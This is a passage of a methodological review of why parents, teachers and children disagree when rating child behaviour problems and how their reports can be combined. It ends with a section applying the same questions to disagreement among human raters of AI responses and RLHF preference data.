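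The adoptive mothers reported fewer problems on average than the children did (.25 compared with .38). In a sample like this, a mother whose mood led her to report more problems would agree more closely with her child, so greater agreement would be a sign of more bias.

De Los Reyes argued in 2013 that mood explains very little of the disagreement between informants, and that its effect often shrinks or disappears when researchers account for family functioning and the severity of the child's problems. But an effect that explains little of the overall variation can still matter for a particular family. Suppose that depression only distorted mothers' reports and correlated with them at .20. It would explain just 4 percent of the variation in those reports, yet a mother two standard deviations above average in depression would score her child .40 of a standard deviation too high, enough to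 push some children over a clinical cutoff.

Mood is also only one possible source of bias. De Los Reyes notes that parents may be unwilling to report disruptive behavior that a teacher reports freely. The depression-distortion hypothesis doesn't cover such parents, so evidence against it doesn't refute much of the case for rater bias.

### What twins reveal about a parent's unique view

Twin studies provide a different test, which needs no observer. Researchers check whether the part of a mother's ratings that the father doesn't share is more alike for identical twins, who have the same genes, than for fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the mother is simply harsh, she should rate both twins harshly, whether they are identical or fraternal. If the unshared part is random error, it should be unrelated between twins. But if she sees something real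 that depends partly on the child's genes, the unshared part should be more alike for identical twins.

A rough formula turns this difference into an estimate of the genetic share:

genetic share = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

For example, if the mother's unique view correlates at .50 for identical twins and .40 for fraternal twins, genes account for about 20 percent of its variation. Influences that both twins share, including a mother's general harshness, account for another 30 percent. If both correlations were .40, the genetic share would be zero.

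Researchers have turned this reasoning into two competing models. In the "rater bias" model, both parents give biased accounts of the same behavior. In the "psychometric" model, each parent also assesses aspects of the child that the other doesn't. *A Test of Rater Biases in Mothers' vs. Fathers' Ratings*, from ASEBA, the organization behind a widely used child behavior checklist, describes how Jolande van der Valk and colleagues compared the models on 3,501 pairs of Dutch 3-year-olds. *A study of parent ratings of internalizing and externalizing problems* made the same kind of comparison on 1,481 pairs of 12-year-olds, and the psychometric model fitted significantly better.

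A model can fit better even when little of the disagreement is genetic signal. In *Twins and the study of rater (dis)agreement*, disagreement accounted for 35 percent of the differences between children in internalizing problems. Genetic effects specific to one rater accounted for up to 17 percent of that disagreement, or at most about 6 percent of all the differences between children. By comparison, *Heritability of behavioral problems in 7 year olds*, which covered 12,310 twin pairs, attributed 30 to 59 percent of the variation in what parents agreed on to genes. Twin data don't show whether the rest of the disagreement is bias or accurate observation, such as a father noticing an effect of the environment that the mother misses.

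Some rating biases can look like genetic effects. A parent with one lively twin and one calm twin may call the lively one hyperactive by comparison. Because fraternal twins usually differ more, this habit pushes their ratings apart more than it does for identical twins, which inflates the estimated genetic share. *Genetic and environmental causes of covariation* found marked contrast effects of this kind in parents' ratings of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After the researchers removed these effects, the genetic correlation between mothers' and fathers' ratings was only modest.

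Most of this evidence also concerns two parents in one home, so it is little help in explaining differences between home and school. Twins at the same school provide a partial test. Baker and colleagues found in 2007 that teachers' ratings were more alike for twins in the same classroom than for twins in different ones. But twins in the same classroom share both a setting and a teacher, so either situational specificity or rater bias could explain the result.

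### The dispute over measurement invariance

Psychologists often check whether a questionnaire works in the same way for everyone who fills it in. A simple model of one question is

expected answer = ν + λ × the informant's overall view of the child

Here ν is the question's baseline and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the overall view. A scale has measurement invariance across informants if every question has the same ν and λ for mothers, teachers and children. Suppose a mother and a teacher consider a child equally disruptive overall, but the teacher gives a higher answer to "leaves the seat". The question then has a different baseline for teachers, and part of any gap between the mother's and teacher's total scores will come from that question.

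In 2022, De Los Reyes and colleagues called for a moratorium on using these tests to detect informant discrepancies in youth mental health. They start from the psychometrician Roger Millsap's definition, under which a measure should work the same way across conditions that are irrelevant to what it measures. If applicants of equal ability from two ethnic groups do differently on an admissions test question, the question is biased and the test is better without it. Home and school, in contrast, are relevant to a child's mental health. Children may leave their seats more in class because teachers require them to sit still for hours. A researcher who deleted a question about leaving their seats because mothers and teachers answered it differently would lose information about where the child has trouble.

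De Los Reyes and colleagues list 12 studies that they think misused the method, including the one that introduced the trifactor model. They argue that earlier publications should have deterred the researchers each time. They call the case "open and shut" and compare the evidence to exhibits in a civil trial.

One of the 12 listed papers has the subtitle "A case for testing measurement invariance in reporter discrepancy research", and the title of another asks whether differences in measurement explain why parents and children disagree about anxiety. Testing matters because if parents take "argues a lot" to mean shouting and teenagers take it to mean debating, their scores describe different behaviors, and the gap between them is a poor measure of context or anything else. Researchers can test for this without treating all disagreement as error. A scale can pass even when a mother and a teacher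 disagree completely about a child, because the test concerns how their answers relate to their overall views, not whether those views match.

The objection therefore applies much more to deleting questions than to testing them. The test would detect a difference in both "leaves the seat" and an ambiguous "argues a lot", but it can't show that the first difference comes from the classroom and the second from the wording. Researchers could keep both questions, report the differences and look for their causes.

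Several pieces of the evidence also don't distinguish different behavior from biased reporting. These include the idea of situational specificity itself and researchers' reliance on informants with different roles. They also include the finding that informants have disagreed for decades, around the world and on many questionnaires, which would also happen if rater bias were universal. Support for different behavior comes instead from studies that compare reports with outside evidence, such as the 2009 study of preschoolers.

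### From a group of children to one child

De Los Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out bias in some discrepancies, but they conclude that "any given instance" is more likely to reflect relevant information than a measurement flaw. This doesn't follow from a correlation between discrepancies and observed behavior. It shows that some of the disagreement is neither noise nor bias, but it could arise even if only a minority of the discrepancies were informative.

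In the 2009 study, 33 of the 64 children whom only the mother flagged (52 percent) were disruptive with her in the laboratory, whether or not they were also disruptive with the examiner. Among all the children, 38 percent were disruptive with their mothers. Of the 36 children whom only the teacher flagged, 14 (39 percent) were disruptive with the examiner, compared with 24 percent of all the children. Children flagged by only one informant were therefore about 15 percentage points more likely than children overall to be disruptive with the corresponding adult in the laboratory. But nine of the children whom only the teacher flagged were disruptive only with their mothers, the same number as were disruptive only with the examiner.

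The other informants may still be right despite these figures. Fifty minutes in an unfamiliar room is a small sample of a child's behavior, and a child who fights at bedtime may cooperate when a stranger gives them puzzles.

### What kind of criterion could separate the causes

A useful criterion has to come from someone other than the informants and cover the settings each of them sees, because observing only one setting favors the informant who knows it. The criterion also has to suit the problem. *Adolescent self reports of social anxiety*, a study of 62 adolescents, found that self-reports corresponded poorly with physiological measures, but that each type of measure separately helped identify the adolescents referred for a social anxiety screening. A report that doesn't match heart-rate data may still be a valid account of how anxious someone feels.

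With observations from both settings and a measure of the mother's depression, researchers could fit

mother's report = a + b₁ × behavior with the mother + b₂ × behavior elsewhere + b₃ × depression + error

Situational specificity predicts that b₁ is larger than b₂, and depression-distortion predicts that b₃ is above zero. Both could be true, and the sizes of the coefficients would show how much each contributes.

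But unbiased reports can look biased when researchers observe behavior imperfectly. Suppose mothers' reports contain no bias and correlate at .80 with their children's real behavior at home, while that behavior correlates at .30 with the mothers' depression. The reports will correlate at .24 with depression (.80 × .30). If the researchers' observations have a reliability of only .50, controlling for them still leaves a standardized b₃ of about .13, although its true value is zero. Researchers would need to observe each child several times, or estimate the reliability of their observations and correct for it.

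Another way to isolate bias is to show every informant the same behavior. Baumann, Pelham and Lang (2004), in *The impact of maternal depressive symptomatology on ratings of children with ADHD*, wrote that earlier studies had not clearly shown a bias, perhaps partly because a mother's history with her own child obscured the results. Their study therefore used both children with ADHD and child confederates, who worked with the researchers. If depressed mothers rate an unfamiliar child's behavior more harshly than other mothers who see the same behavior, differences between home and school can't be the reason. But a mother who judges a stranger's child fairly may still misjudge her own after years of arguments, so this design can't replace observing her with her own child.

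## Which way of combining reports predicts best?

A clinic has to act on a parent's and a teacher's reports before anyone settles why they disagree. One way to choose a method for combining them is to see which best predicts something that matters, such as how much difficulty a child has in daily life. Several studies have each compared methods on the same children, but the best method differed between studies, sometimes by a small margin. The people who supplied the reports often supplied or influenced the outcome measure too.

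### Counting symptoms with the OR and AND rules

Clinicians diagnose ADHD partly by counting symptoms. The diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms of inattention, such as losing things, and nine of hyperactivity and impulsivity, such as fidgeting. The usual threshold for a child is six from either list. When a parent and a teacher both report, clinicians can count a symptom if either informant reports it (the OR rule) or only if both do (the AND rule).

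Suppose a mother and a teacher each report four symptoms of inattention, two of them the same. The OR rule counts six symptoms and the AND rule counts two, so the OR rule puts the child over the threshold although neither informant alone reported enough symptoms. The AND rule can leave a child well below the threshold even when both informants reported enough symptoms, for example if each reports six but only three are the same.

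Garcia-Rosales, Vitoratou and colleagues (2020), in *Differential utility of teacher and parent–teacher combined information*, applied both rules to 1,383 children from the IMAGE project, which recruited children with ADHD and their siblings in eight countries. Parents gave interviews and teachers filled in questionnaires. The parent and teacher symptom totals correlated at only about .12 to .16.

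| Reports used | Six or more inattention symptoms | Six or more hyperactivity symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 75% | 71% |
| Teacher only | 53% | 38% |
| OR rule | 91% | 84% |
| AND rule | 30% | 23% |

About three times as many children met the inattention threshold under the OR rule as under the AND rule, and more than three and a half times as many met the hyperactivity threshold. Part of the gap arises because the AND rule requires both informants to report the same symptoms. Parents put 1,034 children over the inattention threshold and teachers put 732 over it. These counts add up to 1,766, but only 1,254 children met the threshold under the OR rule, which includes every child either informant put over it. At least 512 children were therefore counted twice, meaning that both informants reported six or more symptoms. Only 419 met the threshold under the AND rule, so for at least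 93 children, both informants reported six or more symptoms but agreed on fewer than six.

How severe a child's problems had to be for a symptom to count depended mostly on the parent's report under the OR rule and on the teacher's under the AND rule. This makes sense because parents reported more symptoms, with a median of seven for hyperactivity compared with four for teachers. Symptoms usually met the OR rule because the parent said yes and failed the AND rule because the teacher said no. The roles would presumably reverse in a group where teachers reported more. Some of the difference may also come from the method, since an interview can draw out symptoms that a questionnaire misses.

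Garcia-Rosales and colleagues suggest using the OR rule to find milder cases and the AND rule to judge severity, but they didn't test how well either rule predicts an outcome. Clinicians had already diagnosed 1,260 of the 1,383 children with ADHD, but at most 735 (419 + 316) could have met either threshold under the AND rule. The rule would therefore exclude at least 525 diagnosed children, though we can't tell from these figures whether the rule or the diagnosis was wrong.

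### Averaging compared with the two rules

Martel, Schimmack and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of symptom ratings from multiple informants in ADHD diagnosis*, compared averaging with both rules in 725 children. They preferred averaging because they found that informants agreed only weakly about specific symptoms. A mother and a teacher can agree that a child is inattentive but notice different signs of it, as must have happened with some of the 93 children above. An average over all the symptoms keeps this general agreement, while the AND rule discards much of it. Averaging also let Martel and colleagues cut the questionnaire from 18 items to 8 without a significant loss of validity.

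Martel, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple informant average integration of ADHD symptom ratings predictive of concurrent and longitudinal impairment*, followed 800 children, 480 of them with ADHD, for six years from childhood into adolescence. The outcomes were impairment rated by clinicians, academic skills rated by teachers, and social skills rated by parents and the children. Scores from all three methods were strongly related to these outcomes. Averaging predicted them best, both at the time and later, but Martel and colleagues describe the advantage as slight.

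A slight advantage can look large in a regression when the competing scores are nearly the same. In this study the three scores correlated with one another at .78 to .96. Suppose the average correlates at .50 with later impairment, the OR score correlates at .48 with it, and the two scores correlate at .96 with each other. Separately, they explain 25 and 23 percent of the variation in impairment. If a researcher enters both in one regression, the standardized coefficient for the average is

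(.50 − .96 × .48) / (1 − .96²) = .50

and the coefficient for the OR score is zero. The regression makes the OR score look useless, although a clinic that used it would predict almost as well.

Shemmassian and Lee (2012), in *Comparing Four Methods of Integrating Parent and Teacher Symptom Ratings*, compared the OR and AND rules with using only the parent's or only the teacher's ratings in 232 children, about half of whom had ADHD. Parents' ratings alone best identified children with impairment overall. Teachers' ratings alone best identified children whom their peers disliked, but only when the researchers divided children into categories instead of using the full range of scores. None of the four methods identified children with academic difficulties well. So a single report can predict better than a combination if that informant is well placed to judge the outcome.

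### Entering each report separately

Researchers can also use a regression to weight each report separately instead of combining the reports beforehand. Aitken, Plamondon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Systematic Integration of Multi-Informant Externalizing Ratings in Clinical Settings* with 2,264 young people aged 6 to 18 who had been referred to a Canadian hospital's outpatient mental health services. Parents, teachers and the young people themselves had rated attention problems, rule-breaking and aggression.

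The researchers compared five methods. One took the highest rating any informant gave on each scale and averaged these across scales, much as the OR rule counts a symptom if any informant reports it. Another entered the parent's, teacher's and young person's scores separately. The other three used a latent-variable model with the parent as the reference informant and separate factors for what was specific to the teacher's and young person's reports. Two of these also took age and sex into account, in different ways. Aitken and colleagues had expected the more detailed models to predict better.

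Instead, separate scores did as well as or better than every other method. They explained more of the variation in parent-rated impairment than any other method, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The intervals for all five methods overlapped for the other two outcomes, which were whether the young person had more than one psychiatric diagnosis and how many clinical visits they made. All the methods explained much less of the variation in these outcomes than in impairment.

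The latent-variable model may have been unlikely to predict well because it fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was .88, below the .90 that researchers often treat as a minimum, and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was .11, above the usual limit of about .08. The study is therefore stronger evidence about this particular model than about latent-variable methods in general.

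Separate scores also have a built-in advantage over a plain average, which was not among the five methods. With three informants the regression is

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × parent + b₂ × teacher + b₃ × young person + error

An average is the special case in which b₁, b₂ and b₃ are equal. Letting them differ can't worsen the fit in the data used to estimate them, but in a small sample some of the improvement will be due to chance. If an average explains 26 percent of the variation, two extra weights with no predictive value would still add about 1.2 percentage points in a sample of 127 people, and less than 0.1 in a sample of 2,264. Separate weights are therefore safer for a large hospital sample than for a typical laboratory study.

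A useful second report can also fail to reach statistical significance because the sample is small. In *Multi-informant reports of preschool mental health*, parents' reports, with age and gender, explained 33 percent of the variation in clinicians' judgments of how well preschool children were functioning. Educators' reports added another 2.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a sample of about 90 children, and the same gain would have been significant with about 110. Aitken and colleagues, who had reports from 1,192 teachers, found that teachers' ratings helped predict both impairment and multiple diagnoses. Sample size could explain the difference between the two studies, so it needn't mean that preschool educators know less than schoolteachers.

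### Outcomes that share a source with the reports

A report predicts an outcome better if the same person supplies both, even when that person is no more accurate than anyone else. Suppose accurate observation gives a parent's rating and a teacher's rating the same correlation of .30 with parent-rated impairment. Suppose also that the parent's general tendency to report trouble accounts for 20 percent of the variation in both the parent's rating and the impairment score. This tendency adds

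√.20 × √.20 = .20

to the parent's correlation, which becomes .50, while the teacher's stays at .30. The parent's rating now appears to explain 25 percent of the variation in impairment instead of 9 percent.

This inflation helps a method that gives the parent's report its own weight more than one that mixes it with other reports, because mixing dilutes the effect. None of the studies that found one method best relied only on outcomes that were clearly independent of the informants.

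| Study | Outcome | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues, 2015 | Diagnosis by a team of clinicians | The assessment included parents' and teachers' ratings |
| Martel and colleagues, 2021 | Impairment, academic skills and social skills | Teachers rated academic skills, and parents rated social skills |
| Aitken and colleagues | Impairment, multiple diagnoses and clinical visits | Parents rated impairment and could influence the other two |
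| *Integrating Multiple Informants’ Reports* | Observed anxiety and referral | The third informant apparently saw the behavior that raters judged, and parents chose which study to join |

In the Canadian study, separate scores had a clear advantage only for the outcome that parents rated. Shared-source inflation would produce this pattern, although the other outcomes were also harder to predict, which left less room for any method to outperform the others. Shared-source inflation can't explain everything, because teachers' ratings also predicted parent-rated impairment. The young people's own ratings predicted the number of clinical visits but not impairment. Aitken and colleagues suggest that self-reports may capture how much help young people feel they need.

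Researchers can avoid the simplest form of the problem by using different people for the two measurements. *Whose School Is Safe?*, which used reports from pupils, teachers and principals in 12,955 schools, randomly divided each school's pupils so that no pupil supplied both the report on safety and the outcome. It repeated the division 50 times and averaged the results. Pupils still accounted for 95 percent of what the three groups' reports explained about belonging at school and 75 percent of what they explained about bullying, but only 44 percent for mathematics scores. These are shares of a small total, because the three groups' reports together explained only 1 to 13 percent of the differences between schools.

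Dividing the pupils prevents one child's habits from affecting both sides of the comparison, but a viewpoint shared by pupils in the same school can still affect both. The researchers also asked pupils whether they felt safe themselves, but asked principals how much of a problem fights and intimidation were. This difference in questions may partly explain why pupils' reports predicted belonging better.

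### A third informant who watched the same behavior

*Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports*, a 2020 study of social anxiety in 127 adolescents by Bridget Makol and colleagues, reports the strongest figures for any method. The trait score, the weighted combination of three reports that represents what they share, predicted observed anxiety with standardized coefficients of .47 to .67, even after the researchers accounted for single reports and a composite of reports. By comparison, individual informants' reports of internalizing problems typically correlate with observed behavior at .01 to .15.

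The trait score also predicted which adolescents were in the clinic-referred group, with odds ratios of 2.66 to 6.53. If one in three adolescents is in that group, odds ratios of this size would raise the chance to between 57 and 77 percent. But adolescents counted as "referred" if their parent had answered an advertisement for an anxiety assessment rather than one for a study of parent-child interactions. Parents who already saw their child as anxious were probably more likely to answer the first advertisement.

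Trained raters judged observed anxiety from the adolescents' behavior in staged social encounters, so it looks more independent, but the third informant apparently saw those encounters too. The untrained observers did so in the later study from the same project, by Charamut and colleagues, who describe the trained raters as having "complete contextual overlap" with these observers. They also cite the 2020 study as evidence that such observers' reports relate to the trained raters' judgments.

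The later study gives an idea of how much the third informant matters. Its loadings for anxiety when talking to people, combined with its correlations between the three component scores and the trained raters' judgments, imply roughly these results:

| Score | Correlation with judged anxiety |
|---|---|
| Parent's report | .27 |
| Adolescent's report | .36 |
| Observer's report | .52 |
| Average of parent and adolescent | .37 |
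| Average of all three | .52 |
| Trait score | .51 |

These figures are estimates, because the correlations with judged anxiety used component scores summed across six questionnaires. Even so, the trait score predicts no better than a plain average of the same three reports, or than the observer's report alone. Adding the observer's report to the parent's and adolescent's does help, raising the explained variation from about 14 to 27 percent.

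The loadings also imply that the trait score and the three-report average correlate at .999. If the loadings were similar in 2020, the trait score could have predicted barely better than an average of the same three reports. Its success would be much easier to explain if the composite left out the observer's report. In that case, the result would be good evidence for adding an informant who sees the adolescent among strangers, but weak evidence for the way the trait score is calculated. It also would not show whether the observer's report predicts anxiety in other encounters.

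### Why different methods win

The studies compared their best methods with different alternatives, so their results don't conflict. Averaging predicted better than the OR and AND rules, which reduce each symptom to present or absent, but the 2021 study did not compare it with separate scores. Separate scores predicted better than the highest rating, which ignores the lower reports, but not better than a plain average. The trait score's advantage over a composite can't be generalized to informants such as a mother, father and teacher, because they don't provide the contrasts it needs.

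A fairer comparison would give every method the same informants, estimate any weights on one group of children and test them on another. Someone who had neither supplied nor seen the reports would judge the outcome, ideally from behavior in several settings. Until researchers do this, averaging is a reasonable default for a small study, and separate scores are better when the sample is large enough to estimate their weights. A clinician assessing a single child can't estimate weights from that child's three reports and would need to take the weights from a large study of similar children. Aitken and colleagues call for tools to help clinicians consider several reports systematically, but see too little evidence so far to prefer complex models over simple ones.

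## Do raters of AI responses disagree for the same reasons as parents and teachers?

A parent and a teacher may disagree about a child because the child behaves differently with each of them. Two paid raters who read the same transcript see the same behavior, so if they disagree, they must have different standards, know different things, read the text or the question differently, or make mistakes.

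Raters of AI responses are more like parents and teachers when a user, an outside reviewer and a domain specialist all judge the same system. The user knows what they wanted and whether the advice worked, much as a parent knows what happens at bedtime. The parallel is also closer when people use a system for different work.

### Users and outside reviewers

The results most like the clinical ones come from a study of an Alexa assistant that guides people through recipes and do-it-yourself tasks. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) used 100 conversations, 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5. Three annotators read the transcripts and scored them from the user's point of view. When all ratings were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators' ratings correlated at .70 with one another but at only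 .24 with the users' ratings, close to the .60 and .28 in the 1987 meta-analysis.

The annotators rated the sampled conversations about 0.3 points lower than the users did. Ferreira and colleagues think the annotators were stricter because they gave an average of 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4, but 3.4 matches the average for all rated conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each rating, so its user average must be 3.0. A slightly stricter standard would also leave most conversations in the same order, so it can explain little of the low correlation.

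Noise in the users' ratings may also have lowered the correlation, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Each user rated their own conversation, so noise here includes differences in how generously users rate. If users and annotators were judging the same quality, and noise alone lowered the correlation from .70 to .24, then only about 8 percent of the variation in users' ratings could reflect that quality (.24²/.70), which seems too low. Users probably also judged things the transcript doesn't show, such as whether the recipe suited them.

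The same study has a weak parallel to situational specificity. Among users who started a task, those following recipes gave an average rating of 4.01, and those doing home projects gave 3.72. The researchers suggest that the recipes were better curated, which would mean the assistant did perform differently in the two settings. But users chose their own tasks, so the two groups may have differed too.

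Outside reviewers don't always agree with one another this well. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with a language model about an emotional experience or a factual topic, then rated the conversation. Three annotators later rated how much they liked 96 of the conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the users' at .14 for emotional conversations and .35 for factual ones.

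Some of that gap comes from the annotators' unreliability. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below .25 on every question. If a single annotator's reliability was about .25, the averaging formula gives a reliability of .50 for the average of three annotators. Correcting for this raises the correlations to about .20 and .50, so the users still appear to have seen the conversations differently, especially the emotional ones.

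A transcript can leave out how the user felt during the conversation. In one example, a user gave the chatbot 2 out of 5 for matching their style of speech, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.33. The user had started out formal and become more casual, like the chatbot. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user may have felt they had to adjust, while the annotators may have focused on how similar the two sounded by the end.

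Emotions are also hard to judge from outside. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, participants' reports of their own emotions agreed only weakly with outside annotators' labels (alpha of about .21). In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had three annotators predict which of two responses a participant had preferred in an emotional conversation. The annotators' accuracy ranged from 50 percent (chance) to 72 percent. This pilot had only seven conversations, so the figures are rough.

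AI judges may be more lenient than users, the opposite of the Alexa annotators. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to predict whether users of a Chinese AI assistant had reacted well or badly to a response. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89 percent of the good reactions but only 62 percent of the bad ones, and every other model also did better on the good ones. The researchers inferred many bad reactions from behavior such as repeating a question, so some of the models' apparent errors may be cases where the user was not dissatisfied.

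### When everyone reads the same text

Raters can disagree about the same text because they differ in what they know. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They looked for replies that endorsed the writer's view of events, for example by agreeing that a sister had acted out of spite. A majority vote of untrained raters caught only 60 percent of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The AI endorsed the writer's view more often when told to reply as a friend than as a therapist, but untrained raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful.

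Unlike parents, who lack a teacher's knowledge of school, the untrained raters had all the evidence but missed something in it, so training might help them. The comparison also uses the clinical raters' judgment as the standard, and it doesn't show whether the replies they flagged harmed anyone.

Experts can also disagree with one another. Three mental-health experts rated the same AI responses for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), and a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only .27. Agreement was worst on the highest-stakes items, and it was below chance on whether the AI had kept to appropriate boundaries. The experts held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress. Adding more experts would make the average rating more stable, but it wouldn't settle which of these views the developer should adopt.

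Some qualities are harder for any outsider to rate. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked crowd workers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A single rating had a reliability of .30 for the accuracy of the recommendations, but .15 for rapport and .12 for humanness. Averaging about five ratings raised the reliability for accuracy to .69, while humanness would need about 16 ratings to reach the same level. Parents and teachers likewise agree less about problems that are harder to see.

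### How stable one person's judgments are

All these comparisons are between different people, so they can't show how much of the disagreement would remain if each person answered again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests. Participants compared two replies to each of several queries they had previously sent to ChatGPT, where one reply drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68 percent).

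Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 24 cases may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. If all were reversals, the result is what we would expect if each person chose their usual favorite 80 percent of the time:

.80² + .20² = .68

Even a perfect model of these people could then predict a single choice at most 80 percent of the time, so part of a reward model's apparent error is due to raters' inconsistency.

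Participants repeated 74 percent of their strong preferences and 59 percent of their slight ones. It is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more reliably, but with so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on strong preferences.

Judgments of how similar two AI responses are seem more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated similarity on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. All 24 repeat ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original, while ratings from two different annotators were that close only 78 percent of the time. If annotators differed from themselves as much as from each other, all 24 repeat ratings would be that close only about three times in a thousand. The annotators therefore seem to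 have had stable differences in how they judged similarity.

Unstable individual judgments can still produce a stable average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about how to place advertisements in AI responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of about .97. But a bias that most raters shared would appear in both halves, so this result doesn't show that the average is right.

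The finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds. They didn't measure inconsistency by asking people the same question twice. Instead they calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within one harm theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random

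A low value means that a rater gives similar scores to all prompts on a theme. A rater who scores a request for bomb-making instructions at 95 and a question about the history of explosives at 20 would tend to look inconsistent, although the two prompts deserve different scores. Removing raters who look inconsistent might remove some of the most careful ones.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found that using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts. That would be about 11 percent if the simulation covered all of the roughly 150 prompts in PluriHarms.

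### Changes in a rater's state

A rater's judgments may also change with their mood or working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such changes. They suspect that raters under sustained stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a reply by δ, then

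observed chance = usual chance + f × δ

If 20 percent of judgments come from stressed raters, and stress makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one response, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That is a reward difference of only 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model, but reinforcement learning could amplify the bias if it recurs across many similar prompts. Like any shared bias, it would remain after averaging.

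Their audit would look for preferences that drift during a session, shift after a run of distressing prompts, or change in many raters at once. Nobody has tested it on real raters, and the figures above are illustrations. The planned pilot study would measure only emotional language in the outputs of three versions of an open model called Tulu 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show whether the raters' state caused any difference. Testing their prediction that preferences change with exposure to distressing content would require records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

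The idea resembles the depression-distortion hypothesis, but it should be easier to test, because a saved pair of responses stays the same whatever the rater's mood. A developer could randomly assign some raters to judge ordinary pairs before a block of distressing material and others to judge the same pairs after it. If the two groups chose differently, the work must have affected their judgment, though the cause could be fatigue or practice rather than stress.

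### Separating instability from stable differences

A developer can extend Saravanan and colleagues' repeat-judgment test by comparing people within and between groups, which shows how much of the disagreement is specific to the groups. Suppose users and professional reviewers judge the same pairs, with these invented results:

| Who judges the pair | How often the two choices differ |
|---|---|
| One person, twice | 32% |
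| Two people from the same group | 38% |
| One person from each group | 46% |

The first figure measures instability. Stable differences between individuals in a group add 6 points, and differences between the groups add another 8. Those 8 points are the average squared gap between the two groups' chances of choosing a given response, so the typical gap is √.08, or about 28 percentage points. If the last two figures were equal, the developer would have no reason to treat users and reviewers as separate groups.

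For numerical ratings, the developer also needs overlapping assignments. If every rater scores a different set of responses, a harsh rater looks the same as one who happened to receive bad responses. Müller and colleagues had several people rate each conversation and each person rate about nine, which allowed them to fit

rating = average + conversation effect + rater effect + error

The rater effect represents how harsh or generous a rater is. Using a simpler model without this effect, Müller and colleagues found a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities they studied. They attribute this to differences in harshness, but their reliability formula counts those differences as error in both models. Harshness alone therefore shouldn't reduce a reliability of .30 to zero, and the zeros may result from a problem with the estimation.

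Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats measure one person's consistency only roughly. A rater who would repeat 80 percent of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 percent, so a developer should exclude only people with very low scores. Screening raters by demographic or psychological traits instead is unlikely to work, because these traits explained almost none of the differences in Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency.

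### A panel with two contexts and two perspectives

Kraemer and colleagues' mix-and-match rule suggests how a developer might choose raters on purpose. Suppose the two contexts are programming help and personal advice, and the two perspectives are the user who had the conversation and an outside reviewer who reads it. The rule requires ratings in at least three of the four combinations. Here are invented average scores out of 100 for one system:

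| | Programming | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 70 |
| Outside reviewers | 70 | 40 |

The overall average is 65. On average, the system scores 20 points higher for programming than for advice, and users score it 20 points higher than reviewers do. But the gap between users and reviewers is 10 points for programming and 30 for advice. A developer who had saved money by leaving out the reviewers of personal advice would have assumed the same 10-point gap and predicted that they would give a score of 60 instead of the actual 40. Results from Chi and colleagues suggest this could happen in practice, since pleasant advice can have faults that only a trained reader notices. Collecting ratings from both groups for both tasks would therefore be safer.

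Each cell needs many conversations and raters. The same reviewers should judge both contexts, so that the difference between programming and advice doesn't come from having different reviewers. At least two reviewers should read each conversation, and both users and reviewers should repeat some of their ratings several days later. For personal advice, the developer could add clinicians as a third group of raters.

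Users and reviewers differ in who they are and in whether they took part in the conversation. To separate these two effects, the developer could ask some users to review other people's conversations. If they score those as strictly as the professional reviewers do, taking part probably explains the gap in scores. If they still score generously, the professionals probably have different standards.

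No known study has built such a panel for AI feedback, and several of its assumptions are untested. The trait score assumes that a system has some general quality that appears in both contexts, but a good programming assistant may be a poor source of personal advice. The developer would need results from many systems or versions to check this assumption and to calculate trait, context and perspective scores as clinical researchers do. These scores would also describe whole systems, while a reward model has to score individual responses.

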